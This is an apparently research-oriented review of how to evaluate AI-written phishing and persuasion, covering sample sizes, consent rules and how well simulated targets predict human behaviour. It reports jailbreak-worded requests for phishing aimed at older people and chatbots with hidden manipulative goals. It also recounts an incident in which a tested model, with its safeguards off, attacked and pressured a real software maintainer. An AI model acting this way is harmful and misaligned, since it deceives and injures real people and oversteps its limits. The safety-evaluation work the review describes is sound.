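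The researchers screened volunteers for severe distress and kept the conversations platonic. Software checked messages for signs of trouble as they came in, and a staff member read them twice a day. The researchers also had rules for pausing or ending a conversation and for referring people to counseling, but nobody needed them. This is a lot of work for 22 people, but it is hard to see an alternative. Czybik and colleagues read emails before they went out, but an AI that chats all day writes too many messages, too quickly, for anyone to approve each one.

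Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, for lack of time or interest. At that rate, a confirmation study would have to enroll about 290 people for 200 to finish. Because of the daily minimum, the study also can't show how many people would have replied to a stranger at all.

### How many people a study needs

A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level, so that a test of two identical lures would wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time. To compare compliance rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in two separate groups, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

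*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power. For 54% against 12%, the bracket is 0.54 × 0.46 + 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.354, and the squared gap is 0.42² = 0.1764. The answer is 7.84 × 0.354 / 0.1764, or about 16 people per group. (The approximation is a little optimistic for such small groups. A more cautious version gives 19.)

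| Comparison | Compliance rates | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| AI email and control, Heiding and colleagues | 54% and 12% | 16 |
| AI and human partner, Gressel and colleagues, if each person had only one partner | 46% and 18% | 40 |
| Personalized and generic AI email, Czybik and colleagues | 10.0% and 3.7% | 250 |
| AI and human text messages, Brigham Young University | 28% and 21% | 590 |
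| Two hypothetical lures in a confirmation study | 15% and 10% | 680 |

The numbers rise quickly because the gap is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people.

The Brigham Young figures come from KSL, a Utah news outlet, which reported in 2026 that AI-generated messages fooled people about 28% of the time and human-written ones 21%. The original source is probably *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, a pilot study by Francia, Taylor and colleagues (2024). Each of 25 volunteers ranked twelve text messages personalized for them, six by GPT-4 and six by students, and marked the point in the ranking above which a message would have deceived them. That makes 150 judgments of each kind, about a quarter of the 590 needed to detect a seven-point gap reliably. Having every volunteer judge both kinds helps somewhat, but is unlikely to make up the difference.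 If these are the right data, the gap could easily be chance.

News reports of such studies also tend to present what participants said they would do as what they did. KSL reported that messages mentioning a coworker are 2.3 times more likely to be clicked on than those from a generic organization, but participants in *Engineered Persuasion* only said whether they would open the link and never clicked on one. They said they would open it in 47.3% of the emails that mentioned a coworker and 31.0% of those from a department or organization, which is about 1.5 times as often. The 2.3 is probably an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of percentages.

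In the running example, each of the ten cells in the confirmation study has 200 participants, and the control group has another 200. That is just enough to distinguish a lure with 10% compliance from a control with 3%, which takes about 190 people per group. But comparing ten lures with the control creates ten chances of a false alarm. The usual correction is to test each comparison at the 0.5% level, which raises the requirement to about 320 people per group. Ranking the ten lures against each other would take many more, as the last row of the table shows. A confirmation study of this size can therefore show that an attacker model is dangerous, but it can't reliably show which of two similar models is worse.

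### What the rules require

Research ethics in the US rests on the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. It sets out three principles. Respect for persons means that people decide for themselves whether to take part, and that those less able to decide get extra protection. Beneficence means minimizing possible harms and making sure the likely benefits justify them. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so researchers don't pick people merely because they are easy to recruit or manipulate.

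The report allows researchers to withhold information only if the study truly requires it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing participants where appropriate. Researchers may never hide a risk to get people to cooperate.

The Common Rule, the US regulation on research with human participants, turns these principles into requirements. A board may waive informed consent, or let researchers leave parts of it out, only if:

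- the study involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably do it otherwise;
- any use of identifiable private information is necessary too;
- the change doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare;
- participants receive the relevant information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. It is easy to argue that a single phishing email meets this standard, because most people with an inbox receive them anyway. The argument is harder to make for a week of false friendship, and harder still for a phone call in which a relative seems to be in danger. The condition about private information matters for spear phishing, which needs real details about its targets. A board may ask why invented details or a generic lure wouldn't be enough.

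Researchers can also ask participants to agree in advance to being deceived. The Common Rule exempts some brief and harmless studies of adults from most of its requirements, even if they involve deception, as long as participants have agreed to be misled about the study's nature or purpose. But forewarned participants may watch for the deception. To reduce this problem, researchers can wait some weeks after sign-up before sending the deceptive email, so that it arrives among ordinary ones when participants have stopped thinking about the study.

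The Common Rule covers studies that US federal agencies conduct or fund. An AI company that pays for its own study may therefore fall outside it, although a university partner's ethics board will usually apply similar standards. Any ethics review takes time, which is a problem when a model's release is weeks away.

The timing of debriefing affects the results. If an employee clicks and immediately learns that the email was a test, the whole office may know within the hour. If the researchers wait until the end, some people will spend days worrying that they have let a criminal into their computer, and debriefing will correct that belief but not undo the distress. The explanation can also hurt. After Gressel and colleagues revealed that an AI was involved, one participant wrote, "I can’t believe my new friend wasn’t real".

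The Common Rule also requires additional safeguards for people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making, and people who are economically or educationally disadvantaged. Old age alone is not among the rule's examples, and researchers have sent AI-written phishing emails to older volunteers. But dementia would entitle someone to these safeguards, and a researcher can't tell from an email address who has it. The easiest way to satisfy a board is to exclude vulnerable people, as *Engineered Persuasion* did. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because they include some of the people scammers most want to reach. A low compliance rate among the remaining participants may not generalize to those left out.

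### Harms and stand-ins

Some outcomes are off limits even if the participant signs a consent form. An ethics board is very unlikely to let researchers empty someone's savings account, keep their passwords, infect their computer, blackmail them, or convince them that their daughter is in the hospital, so researchers measure milder outcomes instead.

| Harm in a real attack | Stand-in | What the stand-in leaves out |
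|---|---|---|
| Sending money to a fake investment scheme | Installing a harmless app (Gressel and colleagues) | Reluctance to part with money |
| Months of false romance | Seven days of platonic chat (Gressel and colleagues) | Deeper attachment, and doubts that grow with time |
| Giving a password to a fake site | Clicking a link to a training page (Czybik and colleagues) | Second thoughts after the click |
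| Panic about a relative | Judging a recorded call (Heiding and colleagues) | Fear for one's own family |
| An email that exploits a real coworker's name | Rating the email in a survey (Francia and colleagues) | Being caught off guard |

Gressel and colleagues point out that installing an app involves lower stakes than investing money, so their 46% does not predict how many people would lose their savings. App installation can still be a useful stand-in for comparing attackers, if those who are better at getting people to install an app are also better at getting them to send money. Nobody can check this directly, because that would mean trying to get participants to send money, which the stand-in was needed to avoid.

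Researchers can sometimes make a stand-in more like the outcome it represents at little risk. For instance, a fake login page could record that someone typed a password but discard the password itself, which would show whether people continue after the click. Researchers could also give participants a small bonus at the start of the study and then present a lure that asks for it. Participants could lose only that bonus, and the researchers could return it at the debriefing.

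### When consent fails

Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. AI-controlled accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. Some accounts claimed false identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counselor. For some replies, a language model first inferred the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

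The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it was over, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Before the experiment, a university ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After an outcry, Reddit threatened legal action, the university announced stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

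Minimal risk is only one of the conditions for running a study without consent. The researchers could argue that they met it, since strangers on the internet try to change each other's minds every day. But they had no plan to debrief each user they had argued with, and no reliable way to keep out minors or people in distress. They also probably didn't need to go without consent, since Hackenburg and colleagues measured AI persuasion on nearly 77,000 people who had signed up for a study.

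Czybik and colleagues didn't obtain consent either, yet their study is much easier to defend. The employees knew that a phishing exercise was coming, their elected council had agreed to it, and they received an explanation afterwards. The Reddit researchers didn't ask for agreement from the moderators, who had the best claim to speak for the users.

### Keeping the first stage off the internet

The simulated first stage normally gives an ethics board nothing to review, because no people take part. That changes if the attacker model can reach the open internet. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with the model's cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had never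 agreed to take part.

The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks didn't fall, although the model often described attacking as harmful when asked separately. An instruction to leave real people alone is therefore not a sufficient safeguard.

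A social engineering screen needs at least as much caution, because its attacker models are instructed to deceive someone in 24,000 conversations, sometimes with their safety training removed. If one of them can send email, it may target a real person instead of the simulated one. Researchers can prevent this by running the screen on machines with no outside connection and supplying imitation inboxes, websites and accounts. The confirmation study can't be isolated in the same way because its messages have to reach people, but separate software can send them for the attacker model, and only to enrolled participants' addresses.

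## Which published studies come closest to a tiered design?

No published study of phishing or scams appears to have run the same lures on simulated targets and then on people, but three studies come fairly close. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) asked six models for phishing emails and sent AI-written emails to older volunteers. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* pairs a survey of 70 people with automated ratings of nearly 18,000 emails. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) come closest in *LLM Wardens*. They tried the same four scenarios on simulated and human targets, but studied manipulative AI advisers rather than phishing.

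| | Heiding and Lermen | *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* | Wachowiak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 240 requests to six models | 17,916 emails by five models | 16,212 simulated conversations |
| Simulated target | None | None | Language models, in 14 scenarios |
| First-stage score | Whether the model wrote the email | Eight yes-or-no ratings by transcript judges | Whether the target chose what the attacker wanted |
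| Use of the score in choosing what people saw | None, beyond needing a model that would write the email | None | Helped choose the attacker model |
| What people did | Clicked a link or didn't | Rated screenshots | Made a decision after a chat |
| Audit sample | None | None | None |

### Refusals and clicks

Heiding and Lermen gave each model the same forty requests, some worded to get around its safeguards. Another model labeled each reply as complying or refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 complied least. The other four (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek and Llama 4 Maverick) each complied at least 70% of the time with at least one of the four kinds of request.

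For the second stage, 108 people from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California volunteered for a behavioral study on emails. Each received one to three AI-written phishing emails, and 12 (11%) clicked a link. The click rate per email was 4.5%.

| Source of the email | Emails sent | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 91 | 8 | 8.8% |
| Grok | 83 | 3 | 3.6% |
| Claude | 22 | 1 | 4.5% |
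| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT | 33 | 0 | 0% |

(These counts add up to 269 emails, one more than the total in the paper.)

Twelve clicks are too few to rank five models. The difference between Meta and Grok has a p-value of about 0.2. If every email had the average 4.5% chance of a click, GPT's 33 emails would still get no clicks about one time in five. The study had no control email, so it can't show whether AI-written phishing worked better on these volunteers than ordinary phishing would have. Heiding and Lermen suspect that the volunteers were more careful than usual because they knew they were in a study on emails and then received several within days, so the true rate may be higher than 11%.

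The human stage is valuable because it recorded real clicks from a group that scammers target. One person who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had nearly lost money in a real scam recently. But the first stage had very little influence on which emails these people received. The emails came from requests similar to the forty in the first stage, and the paper describes no selection by quality.

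A refusal score would have been a poor basis for selection anyway, because it measures whether a model will write a phishing email and leaves open whether anyone would fall for it. DeepSeek complied readily in the first stage, yet none of its 40 emails got a click. Claude was among the most reluctant, and the one click on its 22 emails is about average. (That one click is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 22%, so this is an illustration rather than a finding.)

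There is better evidence that refusals distort comparisons of persuasive ability. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine automated persuasion tests on the same 15 models and counted each refusal as a zero. The rankings from the eight reliable tests hardly agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.25 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship). Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. Most refusals were on manipulation tasks. Models that refused some tasks but not others lowered the agreement by about a quarter, so refusals explain only part of the disagreement. The choice of screening task may matter just as much, since a model that is good at honest argument isn't necessarily good at deception.

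### What the judges and annotators agreed on

The first stage of *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* rates the emails themselves. The researchers collected 3,268 public Instagram posts from 200 people. Five models then wrote emails that combined a type of attack, such as impersonation, with a detail from someone's posts, such as a location. Three language models judged each email by answering yes or no on eight qualities, including persuasiveness, personalization and the credibility of the sender. The majority answer decided each rating, and no model judged its own work.

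Two human annotators rated 150 of the emails on the same qualities, giving 1,200 labels, and the judges matched 1,173 of them (97.75%). Averaged over the five models, about 90% of the judges' answers were yes. Their errors ran about equally in both directions, so the annotators must have answered yes about as often. If the 150 emails were typical, a judge that always answered yes would have matched roughly 90% of the labels. The real judges clearly did better than that, but only by about 8 percentage points.

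Most of the disagreements concerned the sender's credibility. If more than half of the 27 errors were there, the judges got at least 9% of the credibility labels wrong. This is an unfortunate place for errors, because credibility was one of the two qualities most closely related to how suspicious people found the AI emails. (The other was personalization.)

Even perfect agreement between annotators and judges would not show that recipients would comply, because both were describing the email. The same was true of the human graders in Meta's test of Llama 3. Suppose an email asks the reader to confirm a delivery address. An annotator and a judge could both correctly mark the request as clear and motivating, but a recipient who hasn't ordered anything could still delete it. Whether someone complies depends on what they are expecting, how busy they are and whether they check the sender, and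 none of that is in the text that the annotators and judges read.

Personalized emails make this problem worse. The emails in this study named between 17 and 50 entities, such as people, places and organizations, but usually only one or two came from the target's posts. The models made up most of the others. Unlike the target, a stranger has no way to tell that a friend or event mentioned in an email is invented.

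In the human stage, 70 participants who were not the intended targets rated screenshots of the emails with the links removed. The researchers sent nothing to the 200 Instagram users the emails targeted, because they considered a test on them too ethically problematic. They state that they measured how plausible the emails seemed, not whether an attack would succeed.

The survey included 35 AI emails, one from each model for each of seven types of attack. This was a sensible way to cover the types, but it did not use the judges' scores. Those scores would have been little help, because the judges rated about 16,600 of the 17,916 emails persuasive, so a cut-off at "persuasive" would have rejected only 7% of them. To choose 35 emails, the judges would have needed a finer scale or a direct comparison between emails.

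Still, those 35 emails have judges' labels and human ratings, so the researchers could check whether emails with more yes labels seemed less suspicious to people. The check would be rough, since only three people rated each email, but it would at least compare the first stage with the second, which the 97.75% figure does not.

Language models acting as judges can also disagree with human readers about which message is better. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), 25 AI researchers and several language models compared the output of four persuasion methods. The people favored a version in flowing natural language for its emotional appeal, while the models leaned toward one with a more formal structure. *ScamAgents* (2025), which simulates scam calls, likewise uses people only as raters, not as call recipients. Five people scored 100 transcripts, half simulated and half real.

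### The same scenarios on models and people

Wachowiak and colleagues gave an attacker model a hidden goal and had it advise someone who was about to make a decision. They built 14 scenarios and tried them on simulated targets from seven families of models. Four of the scenarios also went to people:

- Choosing between two job candidates, where the attacker favors the weaker one.
- Setting up a website with a coding assistant that wants access to all the user's personal files.
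- Choosing a business plan to present to a board, where the attacker pushes the riskier plan.
- Picking one of three investment funds, where the attacker favors one with a high broker fee.

The researchers chose Gemini 3 Flash as the attacker for the human study because Gemini models had pursued hidden goals well and stayed in character in the simulation. It also replies quickly, which keeps participants' attention. Each of the 120 participants had four conversations of 9 to 11 turns, two with the attacker and two with an honest adviser. The study mainly tested a second AI that warns users about manipulation, so only about half of the participants faced the attacker without that help. Those participants made the decision the attacker was steering them toward 65.4% of the time.

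The corresponding figure in the simulation was 34.7%, but the comparison is not fair because that figure averages over attackers from seven families and 14 scenarios, whose success rates ranged from under 10% to over 90%. For a closer match, Wachowiak and colleagues reran the four human scenarios with Gemini 3 Flash as the attacker and a mix of weak and mid-tier models as the targets. The simulated targets were still harder to manipulate than people, but in the hiring, board and investment scenarios the attacker's success rates came close to those against people. This match is loose, because about 30 unaided people faced the attacker in each scenario, which gives the human results a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

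The simulation was less accurate in the remaining scenario, access to personal files, which most resembles an ordinary cyberattack. If a screen generally underrated such requests, it would tend to reject the cells that a security team cares about most.

No single simulated target predicted people's behavior well. Each model tended to make the same decision across runs, while people varied, so fifty conversations with one model might produce fifty successes or none. Averaging over several target models brought the results closer to the human ones, though many differences remained. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend their simulation for stress tests and for comparing designs, but advise against using it to estimate how susceptible people are.

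This study has the two stages of a tiered design, with some scenarios shared between them, and the first stage affected the second. But the researchers didn't choose the four scenarios by their simulated scores. People also met only one attacker model, Gemini 3 Flash, so nobody knows whether it was a better choice than the attackers the researchers passed over after the simulation. Testing a second attacker on people, one that had done badly in the simulation, would have given some evidence. The simulation was cheap, at $1,050 for all model use, including preliminary tests.

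Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, also ran one task on an artificial target and then on people, but they didn't use the first stage to choose what to test in the second. A persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by deciding which facts about the proposals to disclose. The artificial target was a simple program that changed its choice only when the facts justified it, so rhetoric had no effect. OpenAI's o3 did very well when it could see the program's information and preferences. When it had to find these out by asking, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well.

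o3 persuaded human targets better than the human persuaders did. Its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the target's knowledge and values, but even without that information it did far better than its results with the bot had suggested. A screen built on this bot would have rejected o3 in the harder version of the task. Because rhetoric had no effect on the bot, a test against it couldn't measure a skill that may well explain o3's success with people.

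A language model playing the target can instead be too easy to persuade. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 try to change people's views on statements such as "Social media are making people stupid", and asked for their level of agreement after every message. About half the people hardly moved. The researchers then compared simulated targets with the human results. An ordinary language model told only to play the target shifted its view even when the persuader was deliberately naive, while a target that tracked its beliefs in an explicit statistical model did not.

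The choice between these simulated targets also changed which persuader models ranked highest, so it could change which cells advance to human testing. Only GPT-5 had been tested on people, so there was no human ranking to show which simulated ranking was right.

### Simulated users in digital health

Researchers who design health apps have a similar problem. An app that helps people quit smoking has to select which message or activity to offer next, but testing every option on users is expensive and may put some of them off. In *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025) used five language models to predict how imagined users in various states of mind would respond to each option, then derived rules from these predictions for choosing what to offer.

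The researchers tested the rules against data from four earlier studies, three on smoking and one on mental well-being, instead of running a new trial. This shows whether simulating first would have helped, but it is weaker evidence than a trial planned around the simulation. All the rules beat the lowest baseline, which was either random choice or the worst possible rule. Only one, a rule from Llama 3.3 70B for when to add human feedback, matched the best rule learned from real users.

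Albers and colleagues also asked people to make the same predictions, and the best language models did about as well as the human raters. Both sets of predictions differed noticeably from what users had done. For messages encouraging smokers to prepare for quitting, the human raters predicted effort less accurately than a baseline that used the average. People who read about someone else's situation can be poor at predicting what that person will do, which is another reason to be careful with annotators.

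Somewhere between 40 and 200 real responses per option were enough to give better estimates than any number of simulated responses, and adding simulated responses beyond about 200 hardly helped. If phishing is similar, a cell's simulated score would add little once the cell had been tested on 200 participants, as in the running example. The simulation would be useful mainly for the 470 cells not tested on people.

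## How well do simulated results predict human ones?

A simulation can predict whether a particular person will comply, what share of the people in a cell will comply, or which cells will have higher compliance rates than others. It can do one of these well and the others badly.

Suppose people comply with four lures at rates of 4%, 8%, 12% and 16%, and two simulators score the same lures:

| Lure | People | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
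|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| B | 8% | 40% | 10% |
| C | 12% | 60% | 9% |
| D | 16% | 80% | 10% |

Simulator X's rates are five times too high, but it ranks the lures in the correct order. Simulator Y gets the overall average exactly right and is never off by more than seven percentage points, but it ranks the weakest lure, A, first. Y is therefore better for estimating how many people would fall for these lures. If only one lure can be tested on people, X is better for choosing it, because going by Y's ranking would mean testing lure A.

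Predicting individuals well is different from predicting a cell's average well. If 10% of people comply, a simulator that predicts "won't comply" for everyone is right about 90% of them, but it gives every cell the same score. A simulator that is often wrong about individuals can still be useful, because its errors partly cancel in an average. If it is typically off by 20 points per person and the errors are independent, its average over 200 people is off by only about 1.4 points (20/√200). Errors that everyone in a cell shares don't cancel. If a simulated target distrusts every email that mentions a bank, 200 runs will give a precise but wrong score for those emails.

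A screen has to rank cells in the right order, so inflated rates are acceptable as long as the inflation is similar across cells. Most published tests instead measure how accurately simulations predict individual responses or the size of effects. The tests below also concern opinions, choices and psychology experiments rather than phishing, so applying their results to a screen takes some interpretation.

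### Counting manipulative tactics

One easy way to score a conversation is to count the attacker's manipulative tactics. Nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues are a good test of this method because the researchers recorded both the tactics and what people did afterwards. Each study covered one subject (public policy, finance or health) in one country. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, then either chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or, as a control, read cards that favored one side.

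The chatbot always had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to oppose a policy. In one version, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. Participants then rated their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or donating part of a $3 bonus to a nonprofit that, unknown to them, did not exist.

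A language model searched the chatbot's messages about public policy for eight tactics.

| Public policy | Cards | Chatbot with only a goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot messages containing a tactic | | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Participants whose view grew much stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Participants who switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
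| Agreed to give money | 12% | 15% | 15% |

(The figures for stronger views cover people who were neutral or already leaned the way the chatbot was pushing. The figures for switching cover those who leaned the other way.)

The chatbot told to manipulate used tactics more than three times as often as the other, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two. Its rates were slightly higher on all four, so counting tactics may have ranked the chatbots correctly, though it would have greatly exaggerated the difference in outcomes.

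The instruction to manipulate mattered more in the health studies, where participants chose between two food supplements. Of those who started out preferring the other supplement, 55% switched after talking to the manipulative chatbot, against 41% with the chatbot given only a goal and 46% with the cards. In finance, both chatbots did far better than the cards (65% and 62% switched, against 35%). It is unknown whether tactic counts would have predicted these differences, because the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, where they had validated their judge.

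Appeals to fear or guilt were more common in conversations that failed to change people's beliefs, while attacking an opposing group and casting doubt on people's sources of information were more common in those that succeeded. No tactic was significantly related to what people did. The chatbot may have turned to fear and guilt when someone was resisting, in which case the number of such appeals partly measures how badly the conversation was going.

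Akbulut and colleagues also generated policy conversations with simulated users. Manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of messages from the chatbot told to manipulate and 22.3% of those from the chatbot given only a goal. Both figures are more than double those from conversations with people, but the order is the same. This is very weak evidence for trusting rankings from simulations, since a random guess would order two conditions correctly half the time, and hardly anyone would expect a model told to manipulate to do it less. It also concerns the attacker's behavior, not whether the target gives in.

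### Forecasting a change of belief

In the hidden-agenda conversations that Shen and colleagues studied, outcome forecasters predicted changes in belief much better than transcript judges did. The forecasters' correlations were 0.38 to 0.46, compared with 0.14 for the judges. The real gap is wider, because only the forecasters had to get the direction of the change right. When direction also counted for the best judge score, its correlation fell to 0.095.

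The forecasters had an advantage, though, because they saw each person's starting rating. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only five points, so the starting rating predicts part of the change regardless of what the chatbot writes.

Their typical error (the root mean square) was also large, at 20 to 22 points on the 100-point scale. A forecaster that gave everyone the average change would have had a typical error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of people's actual changes. Predicting that nobody changes their mind would have been off by about 16 points on average, because that is how far people's ratings moved, up or down.

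| Forecaster | Correlation with actual change | Average size of error, in points | Average bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | −0.1 |
| "No change" for everyone | none | about 16 | |

Only GPT-4o clearly beat the baseline of predicting no change. A forecaster's predictions can correlate fairly well with the actual changes and still be less accurate than this baseline if they show roughly who will change more but get the size of the changes wrong.

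The average bias was under three points for all four models because individual errors canceled out. But three points may not be small, given that the median change was close to zero. The average also covers everyone in the study, so a forecaster could match it while overrating some kinds of conversation and underrating others, as Simulator Y does with its lures.

It is hard to say how well these forecasters would rank cells. Averaging over many people removes much of the noise, so the correlation between cell averages could be well above 0.46. But if a forecaster's success comes mainly from using people's starting ratings, those ratings won't help it rank cells, because random assignment gives every cell a similar mix of them.

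The correlation also varied with the kind of conversation. GPT-4o's reached 0.54 when the chatbot had a harmful goal and a profile of the user. When the chatbot had a profile but a benign goal, the four models' correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that overt strategies are easier to predict. If so, a forecaster would be least reliable on subtle lures, which are among the most important for a screen to catch.

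Giving the forecasters each person's demographics and personality scores didn't reliably help. DeepSeek's correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42, Gemini's barely changed, and GPT-4o's and Llama's fell slightly.

Much richer information can help with predicting individuals. Hullman and colleagues describe a project that built simulations of 1,000 people from in-depth interviews. The simulations reproduced those people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook it two weeks later. So if someone repeated 80% of their own answers, their simulation would match about 68%. But the simulated victims in a screen are usually invented people described in a few lines. Answers to a general survey are also probably more stable than a decision about an unexpected email.

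### Simulating readers one at a time

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared simulated participants with the specific people they were meant to represent. They asked 391 people in the UK to rate their opinion on three topics (a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs) on a five-point scale. For each topic, participants read three comments from r/changemyview, the forum the Zurich researchers had used, and rated their opinion again. Six language models then each played every participant, using the person's real starting opinion, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality traits.

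Five of the six models, all but Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant bias in the opinions people ended up with. But when Pohl and colleagues split the results by topic and by set of comments, they found errors that had canceled out in the total. These errors would disturb a screen's ranking, because a screen would treat each set of comments as a separate cell.

The models also changed their opinions more often than people did, but by less each time. In phishing, where the outcome is usually yes or no, a simulated target that yields slightly to every lure could make weak and strong lures look more alike than they are.

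The starting opinions were essential. When the models had to generate them from the rest of the profile, all six produced too few strong opinions, and their final opinions differed systematically from people's. Removing the demographics and personality traits made no consistent difference in the three models tested this way. These characteristics also had little effect on how much the human participants changed their minds.

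This is awkward for a screen because its simulated targets typically consist of demographics and personality traits. The phishing equivalent of a starting opinion might be whether the recipient is waiting for a parcel, has had a fraud warning that week, or usually checks a sender's address. Pohl and colleagues recommend basing simulations on real data about whatever matters most in the setting. A researcher could survey a few hundred older people or office workers about these circumstances and habits, then give the simulated targets the same mix of answers. Nobody has shown that this would improve a phishing screen, but the survey would be inexpensive and wouldn't involve deceiving anyone.

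Simulations may be even less accurate for long conversations. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which a simulated person's opinion after one round becomes an unrealistic starting point for the next. They tested only a single round, so this is still a prediction. If it is correct, simulations of single emails should be more reliable than simulations of twenty-turn chats.

The result that seems most damaging to a screen concerns how people and models ranked the comments. Participants put the three comments they had read in order of how convincing they found them, and the models tried to reproduce each person's order. The average rank correlations were between −0.04 and 0.02, which is no better than chance. But people disagreed a great deal with each other, and some put first a comment that others put last. No single ranking could have matched them all. A screen needs to predict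 the average reaction to each message, and comparing a model with one person at a time is a poor test of that. (A comment that people call convincing may also not be the one that changes their minds.)

Gemini 3 Flash's sensitivity to wording is more worrying. Half of the participants saw each statement in a negated form. For basic income, the wording made little difference to how people reacted to the comments. Their support fell by 0.43 points with one wording and 0.36 with the other. When Gemini 3 Flash played the same people, support fell by 0.54 points with one and 0.05 with the other. Lures also differ in wording, so simulated targets that respond to differences people ignore will rank some lures in the wrong order.

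### Repeating published experiments

The most encouraging evidence comes from survey experiments. In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond to the materials of 70 experiments, then calculated each treatment's effect by comparing the simulated groups. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual results, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

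*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the published version, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlations stayed high for studies not published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't simply remembering results. However, it systematically overestimated effect sizes.

Shao and colleagues found that always predicting "no effect" in these experiments would have produced many of GPT-4's matches. The correlation doesn't have that weakness. Predicting "no effect" every time may match many small effects, but it doesn't distinguish larger effects from smaller ones, and GPT-4's predictions largely did.

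Cui, Li and Zhou's *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) repeated 156 psychology and management studies with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 in place of people. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the significant main effects found in people, in the same direction. The models' effects were two to three times as large as the human ones, measured by Fisher's *z*. Hullman and colleagues put the correlation between simulated and human effects at roughly 0.5.

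Where people had shown no significant effect, the models still produced one in 68% to 83% of cases, about as often as where people had shown one (73% to 81%). The second range leaves out significant effects in the wrong direction, so the comparison slightly understates the difference. A researcher who sent every lure with a significant simulated effect to the confirmation study would filter out very few.

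Cui and colleagues suggest that some of these false positives arise because language models don't get tired or distracted and their answers vary less than people's. With less variation, even a tiny difference between conditions can be statistically significant. This is another reason to rank cells by the size of their scores and ignore significance.

The lower correlation may also come from noise in the human results. The 70 survey experiments averaged about 1,700 participants each, so their human results were fairly precise. Smaller studies give noisier results, and even a perfect simulator can't predict that noise. On the other hand, Cui and colleagues left out studies that observed behavior, followed people over time or had them interact in groups, because a model can't take part in these the way a person can. They would have had to leave out most of the human phishing studies for the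 same reasons.

Newer models do not clearly predict human results better. Liu, Shang and colleagues rebuilt 12 well-known human studies and ran them on ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 (*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, 2026). They tried four ways of describing the simulated participants, from no description to a full backstory.

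One of their benchmark's two scores estimates the probability that the human and simulated results support the same conclusion: a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect. It ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. A simulation whose results supported all three conclusions equally would score 0.33, so the weakest combinations of model and description were close to useless.

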